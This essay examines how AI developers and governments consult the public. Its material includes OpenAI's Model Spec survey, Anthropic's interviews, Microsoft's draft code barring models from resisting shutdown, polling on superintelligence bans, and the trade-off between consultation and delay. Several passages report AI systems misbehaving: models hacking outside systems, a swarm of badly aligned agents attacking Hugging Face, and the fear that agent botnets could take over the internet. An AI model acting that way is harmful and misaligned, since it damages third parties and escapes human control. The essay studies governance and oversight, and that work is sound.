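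OpenAI then began to consult people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described pilot studies with about 1,000 people in February, and a larger exercise followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), just over 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time.

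This figure is only a rough measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants didn't read the document. The model that did the ranking had also been trained on earlier data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the rules.

OpenAI's researchers turned the main disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with an automated system, and sent them for internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because this could allow large-scale political targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed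 a decision on this.

OpenAI's refusal was reasonable, because participants judged one answer at a time and could not see the effect of a campaign sending millions of tailored messages. OpenAI also gave its reasons, whereas the US government gave none when its AI Action Plan left out thousands of comments on copyright. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood what they wanted. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

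Anthropic heard from far more people in December 2025, when it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in one week. One question was, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The most common hope, at 19 per cent, was to do better and more meaningful work. The most common worry, at 27 per cent, was unreliable answers. Effects on jobs and the economy, and loss of human control over decisions, followed at 22 per cent each.

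The interviewees already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns, so the results probably make the public look keener on AI than it is. The interviews were also closer to customer research than to a consultation, because Anthropic did not link them to any decision. It said they would inform how it builds Claude, and it announced a study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing. Anthropic says more generally that it uses its research on AI's social effects to change Claude's behaviour, but without a list of changes, outsiders can't check how much influence the interviews had.

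In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Staff wrote it with comments from outside specialists and earlier Claude models, and did not put a draft to a public vote. The document explains Anthropic's reasoning at length instead of listing short principles, so the 2023 method, in which people voted on separate statements, would be hard to use for it. Anthropic could still have published a draft and invited comments.

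On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened what Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page calls a public consultation on draft rules for its own models. The company had worked on the draft for five to six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft requires Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure. It is 37 pages long, and Microsoft wants it to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Daws's *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) describes the subject of the consultation as constraints on training and deployment.

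Unlike the interviews, Microsoft's approach lets people comment on exact wording, and once Microsoft publishes the final code, anyone can compare it with the draft. The rule on shutdown matters much more for catastrophic risk than the tone of a chatbot's answers. But a 37-page document will mostly attract specialists and campaigners, whereas Anthropic's 2023 exercise recruited a sample of the population and asked each person for a few dozen quick votes.

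### The decisions developers keep for themselves

Neither these exercises nor Meta's forums on chatbots let the public help decide whether a company should build a more capable model, when it should release one or how fast it should proceed. The method of the 2023 exercise ruled out such questions. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution could not give the model that ability. They would presumably also have removed "Anthropic should not train a more powerful model", since no instruction to a chatbot could achieve that.

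Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that most participatory projects involve the public late, after developers have made the main design decisions. Some critics it discusses warn of "participation washing", in which a company takes people's time and ideas without giving them any power.

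Elmqvist and colleagues concentrate on systems that people build on top of the largest models. They mostly set aside the training of those models because no community could overcome the barriers of cost and scale. Those barriers are good reasons not to expect a town's residents to train a frontier model together, but the public can still help decide whether a company should train one. The city of Cambridge, for example, made Harvard delay research even though the city had no laboratory of its own.

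A company's veto can protect people from a popular but risky idea, as when OpenAI refused to allow tailored political messages. The veto is harder to defend when the company has a financial interest in the answer. Clarifying a rule on political content costs OpenAI little, whereas delaying a model by six months could lose it billions of dollars and its competitive position. A company free to choose can accept the advice that costs little, reject the advice that costs a lot, and still truthfully say that it listened. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

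Supporters can reply that these were trials and that they worked. Before 2023, nobody had trained a large language model on principles that the public had chosen. The experiment showed that a company could do so without making the model less capable, and the resulting model was less biased. Starting with model behaviour also makes sense because a company can act on the answers within weeks and measure the result.

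Developers could also use these tools for harder questions. For example, a developer could use Polis to ask what conditions should apply to releasing a model that can break into computer systems, and include statements such as "The company should wait until outside testers have finished". It could ask this a year in advance, without revealing whether it had such a model. The company could then publish the conditions with the most support across groups and say which it would follow.

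No developer has taken this step, which weakens the argument that the early trials were the start of something larger. Three years after Collective Constitutional AI, companies still ask the public mainly about model behaviour, and Anthropic wrote its most important set of rules for Claude without a public vote. In 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but its survey has so far had a much narrower effect, clarifying how a chatbot writes about politics. The trials show that public input can improve a model, but even the best of them only advised the company, which is level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale.

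### A right to challenge a company's decision

A right to contest developers' decisions would let the public choose which decisions are discussed. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free under a government only if they can both vote for it and effectively challenge what it does. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban apply a similar idea to decisions that AI systems make about individuals, such as refusing a loan. European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some of these decisions. The proposal for frontier AI would extend the right to companies' decisions about the technology itself, such as releasing a model or raising a capability threshold.

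A right to object to an AI company's decision would require the company to announce the decision and give its reasons. People could object on fixed grounds, for example that the company had broken its own safety framework or ignored important evidence. An independent panel would hear the objection and could order the company to answer it, reconsider the decision or delay it.

With this right, the Midas Project could have taken its complaint about missing risk assessments for OpenAI's Astra models to the panel instead of relying on California's Attorney General, and OpenAI would have had to reply.

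The process could take six weeks, with 14 days for people to object and 28 days for the panel to rule. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for that long before announcing it, so a panel could have ruled on the release without delaying it. But for people to object in time, Anthropic would have had to tell the public about the model on the first day of internal use.

Rivals might file weak objections to hold up a competitor, though the panel could reject these early or require a minimum number of signatures. Secret evidence is a harder problem because the panel might need to see test results that would help an attacker, and then explain its ruling to people who could not see them. Embedded evaluators could summarise the evidence, but the public would have to trust them.

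The panel's standard of review matters most. If the panel could check only whether a company had followed its own rules, it would have the same weakness as Illinois's audits. Judging whether the decision was safe enough would make it a regulator, and it would need a regulator's staff and legal authority. Companies are unlikely to grant that much power voluntarily. Meta did agree to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but restoring a post affects a company's business far less than withdrawing a model would.

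A later ruling also can't undo some decisions. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people will copy them within hours, and no panel can get them back. For these releases, the right would have little effect unless an objection suspended publication until the panel had ruled.

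## Surveys, votes and public consent as a condition

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". This goes much further than a right to contest a developer's decisions, which could delay a new model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the statement on October 22, 2025. FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) reproduces the statement in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

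More than 50,000 people soon signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that, unlike a 2023 open letter, the statement does not call for a temporary pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, described it as simply a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, because the public could refuse even a safe system.

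### Four ways to measure buy-in

The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". The cheapest test would be a threshold in an opinion poll, such as 60 per cent support. If true support is 58 per cent, about one in ten polls of 1,000 people will show 60 per cent or more by chance. A company that could commission ten polls and submit the most favourable one would have about a two-in-three chance of passing. A law that used this test would therefore have to fix the pollster, the date and the question in advance.

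The height of the threshold matters just as much. In FLI's own poll of 2,000 American adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30 per cent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34 per cent would accept it only after proof that it was safe and controllable. FLI classed 16 per cent as "bought in", meaning they favoured development through normal business or as fast as possible, and another 16 per cent as ambiguous. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had been waiting for proof then accepted its development, support would reach 50 per cent, or 66 per cent with the whole ambiguous group. A simple majority would be possible, but a three-quarters majority would not, unless some of those opposed in principle changed their minds.

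A vote in a legislature would have clearer legal force. Finland's parliament voted on a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel. The law required a favourable preliminary safety assessment, the consent of the host municipality, a government decision that the project was good for society, and ratification by parliament. The council of Eurajoki, which could have stopped the project, voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000, and parliament ratified the government's decision by 159 votes to 3 the next year. These requirements are close to the statement's two conditions, but superintelligence has no host municipality whose consent could be sought.

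In the United States, a bill to lift a ban would usually need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Some voters might not accept the result as their consent, since trust in the government to regulate AI depends partly on party affiliation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

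A referendum would ask voters directly. In 1978, Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The result was binding in practice, and the plant never opened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted on him rather than the reactor. In 1980, Sweden offered voters three options on nuclear power, all of which included eventually phasing it out, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently. A referendum on superintelligence would need an independent body to write the options, limits on campaign spending and a rule on when to hold another vote. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and a developer could respond to a state referendum by moving elsewhere.

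The last option is for a government to promise beforehand that it will obey the decision of a citizens' assembly. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendation went to a referendum. The assembly recommended in 2017 that the country end its near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed the following year. An assembly on AI could also examine the evidence and propose the terms, then leave the final decision to voters.

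### What people have told pollsters

Gallup asked Americans one of the most direct questions about the speed of AI development, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has asked about regulation, and Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks how people feel about AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* covers a poll by The Economist and YouGov. FLI summarized its own poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

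| Pollster | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April 25 to May 5, 2025; US adults | Keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29 to October 5, 2025; 2,000 US adults | Do you support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% support |
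| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17 to March 20, 2026; 1,330 US adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% "too little" |
| The Economist and YouGov | May 2026; Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast |
| Pew Research Center | June 22 to 28, 2026; US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally |

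Only the FLI question is specifically about advanced AI. Pew's is about daily life. The share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent for three years. Johns Hopkins University also asked mainly about everyday use. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Want More AI Regulations*, over 70 per cent of its respondents wanted a right to deal with a human in settings such as medicine and law, and even daily users of AI wanted regulation.

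People outside the United States are often less worried. In spring 2025, Pew asked its question about excitement and concern in 25 countries. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 per cent across all the countries and 16 per cent in South Korea. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024, and 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

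People can support a policy without caring much about it. In 2025, hardly any Americans mentioned AI when Gallup asked them to name the country's most important problem. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 74 per cent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue and 15 per cent a less important one. But AI could rise from fifteenth to tenth on voters' list of priorities and still decide few votes. A polling analyst interviewed by The Argument, a magazine, worried that only a crisis would move AI up that list. Legislators therefore have less reason to act on these majorities than their size suggests.

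### How the alternative changes the answer

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which researches and polls on advanced AI, asked the same 1,007 likely voters to compare a temporary ban with two alternatives. The ban would outlaw building systems more powerful than today's until further research proved them safe.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
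|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation: users alone are responsible for illegal activity | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails: developers must take safety and security measures against extreme risks | 21% | 66% | 13% |

In AIPI's polling, 63 per cent of voters chose a ban over no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose a ban over guardrails. At least 42 per cent must therefore have chosen the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them. Guardrails beat both alternatives, winning by 78 to 8 against no regulation, so AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reasonably interprets the 63 per cent as a rejection of doing nothing.

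In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This does not show that support for a ban is much higher than 21 per cent, because the statement covered only AI smarter than humans, mentioned no drawbacks and included no alternative policy, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

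Pollsters can also create a difference by how they group the answers. Gallup reported that 79 per cent of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and a further 34 per cent thought it "somewhat important". The two groups total 77 per cent, almost the same as Gallup's figure.

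FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used a similar method when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. That included people who were unsure or gave ambiguous answers, and the roughly 11 per cent who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business. The 64 per cent who opposed development without proof of safety are a better measure of opposition.

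Support for regulation holds up better than support for a ban when pollsters mention the costs. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on each side in summer 2025 before asking for their views. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, according to the University of Maryland, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. A deliberative poll would add discussion among participants to this method.

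A fair test of public buy-in would have to offer people the realistic alternatives. Asking whether they prefer superintelligence to nothing, or a ban to unregulated development, would largely determine the result.

### What insiders expect and the public does not

People can give informed consent only if they understand roughly what they are agreeing to. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups disagreed widely about the near future.

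| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment. The groups therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and how much time it will save. Park (2026) reports in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, that Sacher and colleagues ran each person's answers through an economic model. The median American's answers implied economic growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 per cent.

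The comparison has some flaws. Unlike staff, members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded these answers, so the 39 per cent who expect a Nobel-level discovery are only about 31 to 34 per cent of all respondents. Opinions can also change quickly. When the pollster repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the figure had risen to 44 per cent.

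The public should know what Anthropic's employees expect of the future, even though those employees may be wrong. They see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many stand to gain from its success. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing that recovery takes a week has not given informed consent if the surgeon privately expects it to take a year. An American who supports faster AI because she expects it to help with a quarter of her work has not agreed to AI that replaces most of it. Someone who opposes faster AI may not know how large the benefits could be.

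A pollster could describe both forecasts and ask what people would want under each. If they gave the same answer, the gap would matter little for their consent, but if they changed their minds, a government could not rely on the original answer. People's confidence in their own knowledge would be a poor substitute for this test. In June 2026, 68 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI. When FLI tested people in 2025 on 16 questions about current AI abilities, only 24 per cent got 12 or more right, and just under half knew that AI can deceive humans.

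### The argument for consent

The case for making buy-in a condition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing superintelligence would expose almost everyone to a risk of death or of permanently losing control over their future.
2. Nobody may impose such a grave risk on others without giving them a say in whether to take it.
3. People have not yet had that say.
4. Developers should therefore not go ahead until they have.

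The first premise is a factual claim, and anyone who thinks the risk is negligible can reject the argument on that ground. The premise also fits awkwardly with the statement's other condition, because if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the grave risk would largely be gone, and so would this reason for asking the public. Supporters can reply that "safe" might still mean a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and that scientists have no special authority to decide whether that is acceptable. The statement's backers also worry about harms that technical safety would not prevent, such as mass unemployment and the loss of civil liberties.

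The second premise could mean that every person must agree or that everyone must have a part in a fair decision. The first version gives each person a veto, and 30 per cent of Americans told FLI that they would never accept superhuman AI. The second is more practical, but the people who lose the vote still face a risk that they refused. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By this standard, developers or governments would have to share the benefits with the people who voted no, even after winning the vote.

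Elections combine hundreds of issues, and paying for a chatbot does not mean agreeing to its successors. These facts weaken a possible objection to the third premise, that people elect governments that are free to ban superintelligence and that many choose to use AI. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Developers have mostly consulted the public on how a chatbot should behave, which supports his complaint. Aguirre added that FLI had asked the question, but its poll covered only 2,000 Americans.

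The argument is a reason to ask people before building superintelligence, and it requires that they be free to say yes as well as no. It gives no reason to expect either answer.

### Technologies that spread without a vote

Nobody voted on whether to allow cars, which have killed tens of millions of people, or on electricity or the internet. If those technologies didn't need public consent, it is fair to ask why AI should need it.

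Governments often require approval in advance when one failure could do great harm, as with nuclear power stations. The usual argument against requiring it for advanced AI is that people could learn from early accidents, as governments did when they added seat belts and speed limits after cars were on the roads. That approach would fail if an accident caused human extinction, because nobody could add safeguards afterwards.

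This reply justifies permission, but not necessarily a popular vote. Drug regulators approve new medicines without asking the public about each one, and Americans seem to like that model for AI. In FLI's poll, about 73 per cent supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Respondents most often chose scientific organisations and government regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk itself and give a regulator the power to license superintelligence. This would give the public a say, though a weaker one than a referendum would.

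The timing of a vote is harder to settle, because developers may reach superintelligence through a series of small improvements, whereas Zwentendorf was a single nuclear plant that Austrians could vote not to switch on. A vote on superintelligence would need a capability threshold set well below that level, and someone outside the developer able to tell when a model had crossed it.

### People who would lose the benefits

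Refusing a technology also affects people who were never asked. When Anthropic surveyed Americans in late 2025, 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. If superintelligence could find those cures, some patients would die because of a ban, including patients in countries that had no vote.

One reply is that imposing a danger on people is worse than failing to give them a benefit. Many people accept this distinction, but it does not help someone who dies while waiting. A second is that a refusal, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed later, although too late for some. The signatories mostly give a third reply, that narrower AI tools could find the cures without superintelligence. FLI's respondents seem to have some sympathy with this view. Of these respondents, 83 per cent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI at the level of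 human experts, while 58 per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The third reply fails, however, if some cures need a much more capable general system.

The people who want the benefits would also have a vote, so the objection does not defeat the demand for consent. But it does challenge the statement's choice of a ban as the starting point. If lifting the ban required 60 per cent of the vote, 41 per cent of voters could deny the benefits to everyone else. Supporters of the ban must argue that wrongly allowing superintelligence would be much worse than wrongly delaying it, and the harm from delay depends on how long a verdict takes.

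### Voters in other countries

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. American voters cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, and Pew's international results suggest that people in other countries might answer differently.

The objection is much stronger against a vote to build superintelligence than against a vote to ban it. A country needs nobody's permission to stop its own companies from endangering the world, but its voters have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of foreigners. An American vote could therefore justify a ban in the United States, but not building superintelligence there. A ban in one country might not reduce the danger if a developer elsewhere carried on, so the statement's supporters need other governments to join.

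If every country had to agree, any one of them could block superintelligence forever. Treaties usually require the agreement of fewer countries. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came into force after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could require approval from countries with most of the world's computing power and population.

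American opinion on working with other countries depends on the question asked. Even after reading that China might carry on without restrictions, 55 per cent of respondents in AIPI's survey supported shared international safety standards and 26 per cent opposed them. When Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

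Even a treaty would record only the consent of governments, some of which do not let their citizens vote freely. Surveys and a global citizens' assembly would face the same problem.

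## Whether consultation can keep pace with AI development

A treaty, a referendum or a citizens' assembly takes months or years to organise, and developers usually keep training models in the meantime. Advice that arrives after a company or government has acted has little effect, however carefully the organisers chose the participants.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why new technologies are hard to control. At first, people can change a technology easily but can't foresee its effects. Once they can see the effects, so many businesses and households depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that studied the car early in the twentieth century and thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

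Amodei similarly argues in his September essay that a pause in AI development in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone significantly or to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He believes researchers could now use extra time well, because current models offer plenty of evidence about what can go wrong. But slowing down also costs much more than in 2023, since far more money and many more customers now depend on the next model.

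Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, how much consultation an AI decision needs beforehand depends on how easily it can be reversed. After a public outcry, a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

### How long consultations and laws take

| Process | What the period covers | Length |
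|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI sprint, 2025 | Comment period only | 1 month |
| Global Citizens' Assembly, 2026 | Meetings only | 7 weeks |
| EU Code of Practice | Drafting | 9 months |
| Average citizens' assembly in the OECD's review | First to last meeting | Almost a year |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction in January 2025 to taking effect | 12 months |
| British copyright consultation | Opening to the government's report | 15 months |
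| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction in March 2025 to taking effect | 22 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal in April 2021 to the first duties for general-purpose models | 4 years and 3 months |

AI development moves much faster than public consultation. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In July, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models to make misuse and misalignment significantly more dangerous every couple of weeks.

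However, a general rule only has to be ready before a model gains the ability it is meant to control, even if other models are released first. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a short assembly that began that month could have finished in time, but a new law would probably have been too late.

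The draft SAFE AI Act illustrates the difficulty. Three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as one of the two strongest federal AI bills so far, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress had passed it on December 4, those measures would have begun in June 2028, nine months after the end of the period that worried Amodei. A new regulator would probably spend some of the 18 months on consultation, because it would have to write detailed rules and would normally invite comments on them.

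The White House can act more quickly. In early December, its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI.) Officials can also use existing laws, as California's Attorney General did after the attack on Hugging Face. These routes are faster partly because they don't involve the public.

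### The case against long consultation

Delaying AI development postpones its benefits as well as its risks, and some patients would die waiting for cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Foreign competitors may not wait either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. American developers could lose that entire lead if they paused for the length of an average citizens' assembly.

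Long processes can also produce outdated rules. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add those duties to a bill built around other kinds of AI. However, the slow process also allowed them to fix the omission before the law passed.

Organised opponents can use consultation to obstruct a decision. The US Council on Environmental Quality found that federal environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and opponents of a project can still sue after that. People who want to block AI have a reason to prolong consultation if developers must stop until it ends, but if developers can carry on in the meantime, it is the companies that gain from delay.

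### The case for waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own. A city that waits to dam a valley can still build the dam next year, but it can't easily restore the valley after flooding it. Similarly, a government that delays a dangerous model can approve it later.

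Outsiders may also catch errors that a developer has missed or ignored. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. With no product to launch, an assembly or independent panel would have had less reason to dismiss those warnings, but it would first have had to know they existed.

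A few months' debate can also improve a law. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws. Passing the June draft immediately might have blocked New York's and Illinois's laws before they took effect. Supporters of a single national rule would not see this change as an improvement.

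### When waiting pays

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a consultation takes t months and each month of delay costs D. Let p be the chance that public input improves the decision, and B the gain if it does. Waiting pays if

p × B > D × t

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. Let one unit be the value lost in a month's delay, so D = 1. The longest wait worth accepting is then p × B months.

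| Chance that input improves the decision (p) | Longest wait if B = 10 | If B = 100 | If B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 5% | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| 20% | 2 months | 20 months | 17 years |

Someone who thinks a bad decision about AI would be as harmful as a ten-month delay should not wait long for consultation, even if the public often gives good advice. Someone who thinks it could cause a catastrophe a hundred times worse should wait ten months for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it. The two could agree completely about how wise the public is. They disagree mainly about B, the harm a bad decision would do, which has no upper limit, whereas p, the chance that consultation prevents that harm, can't exceed 100 per cent.

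Longer consultations may give better advice, but each extra month is worthwhile only if it raises p, the chance of improving the decision, by more than D/B, where D is the loss from a month's delay and B is the benefit of a better decision. With D = 1 and B = 100, that is one percentage point. Suppose a one-month comment period has a 3 per cent chance of improving the decision, a three-month assembly 15 per cent and a year-long assembly 20 per cent. After subtracting the loss from delay, their expected benefits are 2, 12 and 8 units, so the three-month assembly is the best choice even though the year-long one is more likely to improve the decision.

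Development usually continues during a consultation, rather than stopping as the example has assumed so far. Consultation then does not hold up development, but the advice may come too late. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that developers pass the point after which no one can change the decision. The chance that advice from a consultation lasting t months arrives in time is 0.9ᵗ, which is 90 per cent for one month, 53 per cent for six and 28 per cent for twelve.

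Take a six-month consultation with p = 10 per cent:

| Gain from a better decision | Value if development stops | Value if development continues |
|---|---|---|
| B = 100 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 × 0.53 = 5.3 |
| B = 1,000 | 100 − 6 = 94 | 100 × 0.53 = 53 |

With these numbers, stopping is better only if B is above about 128. People who expect a modest gain from public input should therefore want consultation alongside development, while those who fear a catastrophe should want a pause. A pause by only one company is worth less than in the table, because its rivals could still pass the point of no return.

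### The industry asks for ways to slow down

In 2026, many employees of AI companies began to argue that they needed more time. On July 28, 1,134 of them published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

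*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the staff's letter. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Employees who had worried privately could now see that staff at rival companies were worried too. The signatories wrote that society, as well as industry and government, may need to buy time, but they did not suggest how the public could help decide when to do so.

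Amodei went further in September. He argued that AI was advancing much faster and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of badly aligned agents could do. In addition to embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

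He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He also argued that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it time for "the necessary public deliberations". A year or two is long enough for an average citizens' assembly, and even for a law like SB 53. But none of his three steps is a form of consultation, and a say in how people use AI does not extend to whether companies build it.

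### Pace, direction and who decides

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, answered the employees' statement three days later in a post titled "Pacing is not direction" on the blog *Thinking in Public*. She objected that slowing AI development does not change its direction. A company that takes twice as long to build a system for replacing office workers still builds the same system. Slowing down also doesn't settle who owns the technology or what problems it should solve. In September, Dignum argued that AI itself would not kill everyone, but that giving companies control without accountability might.

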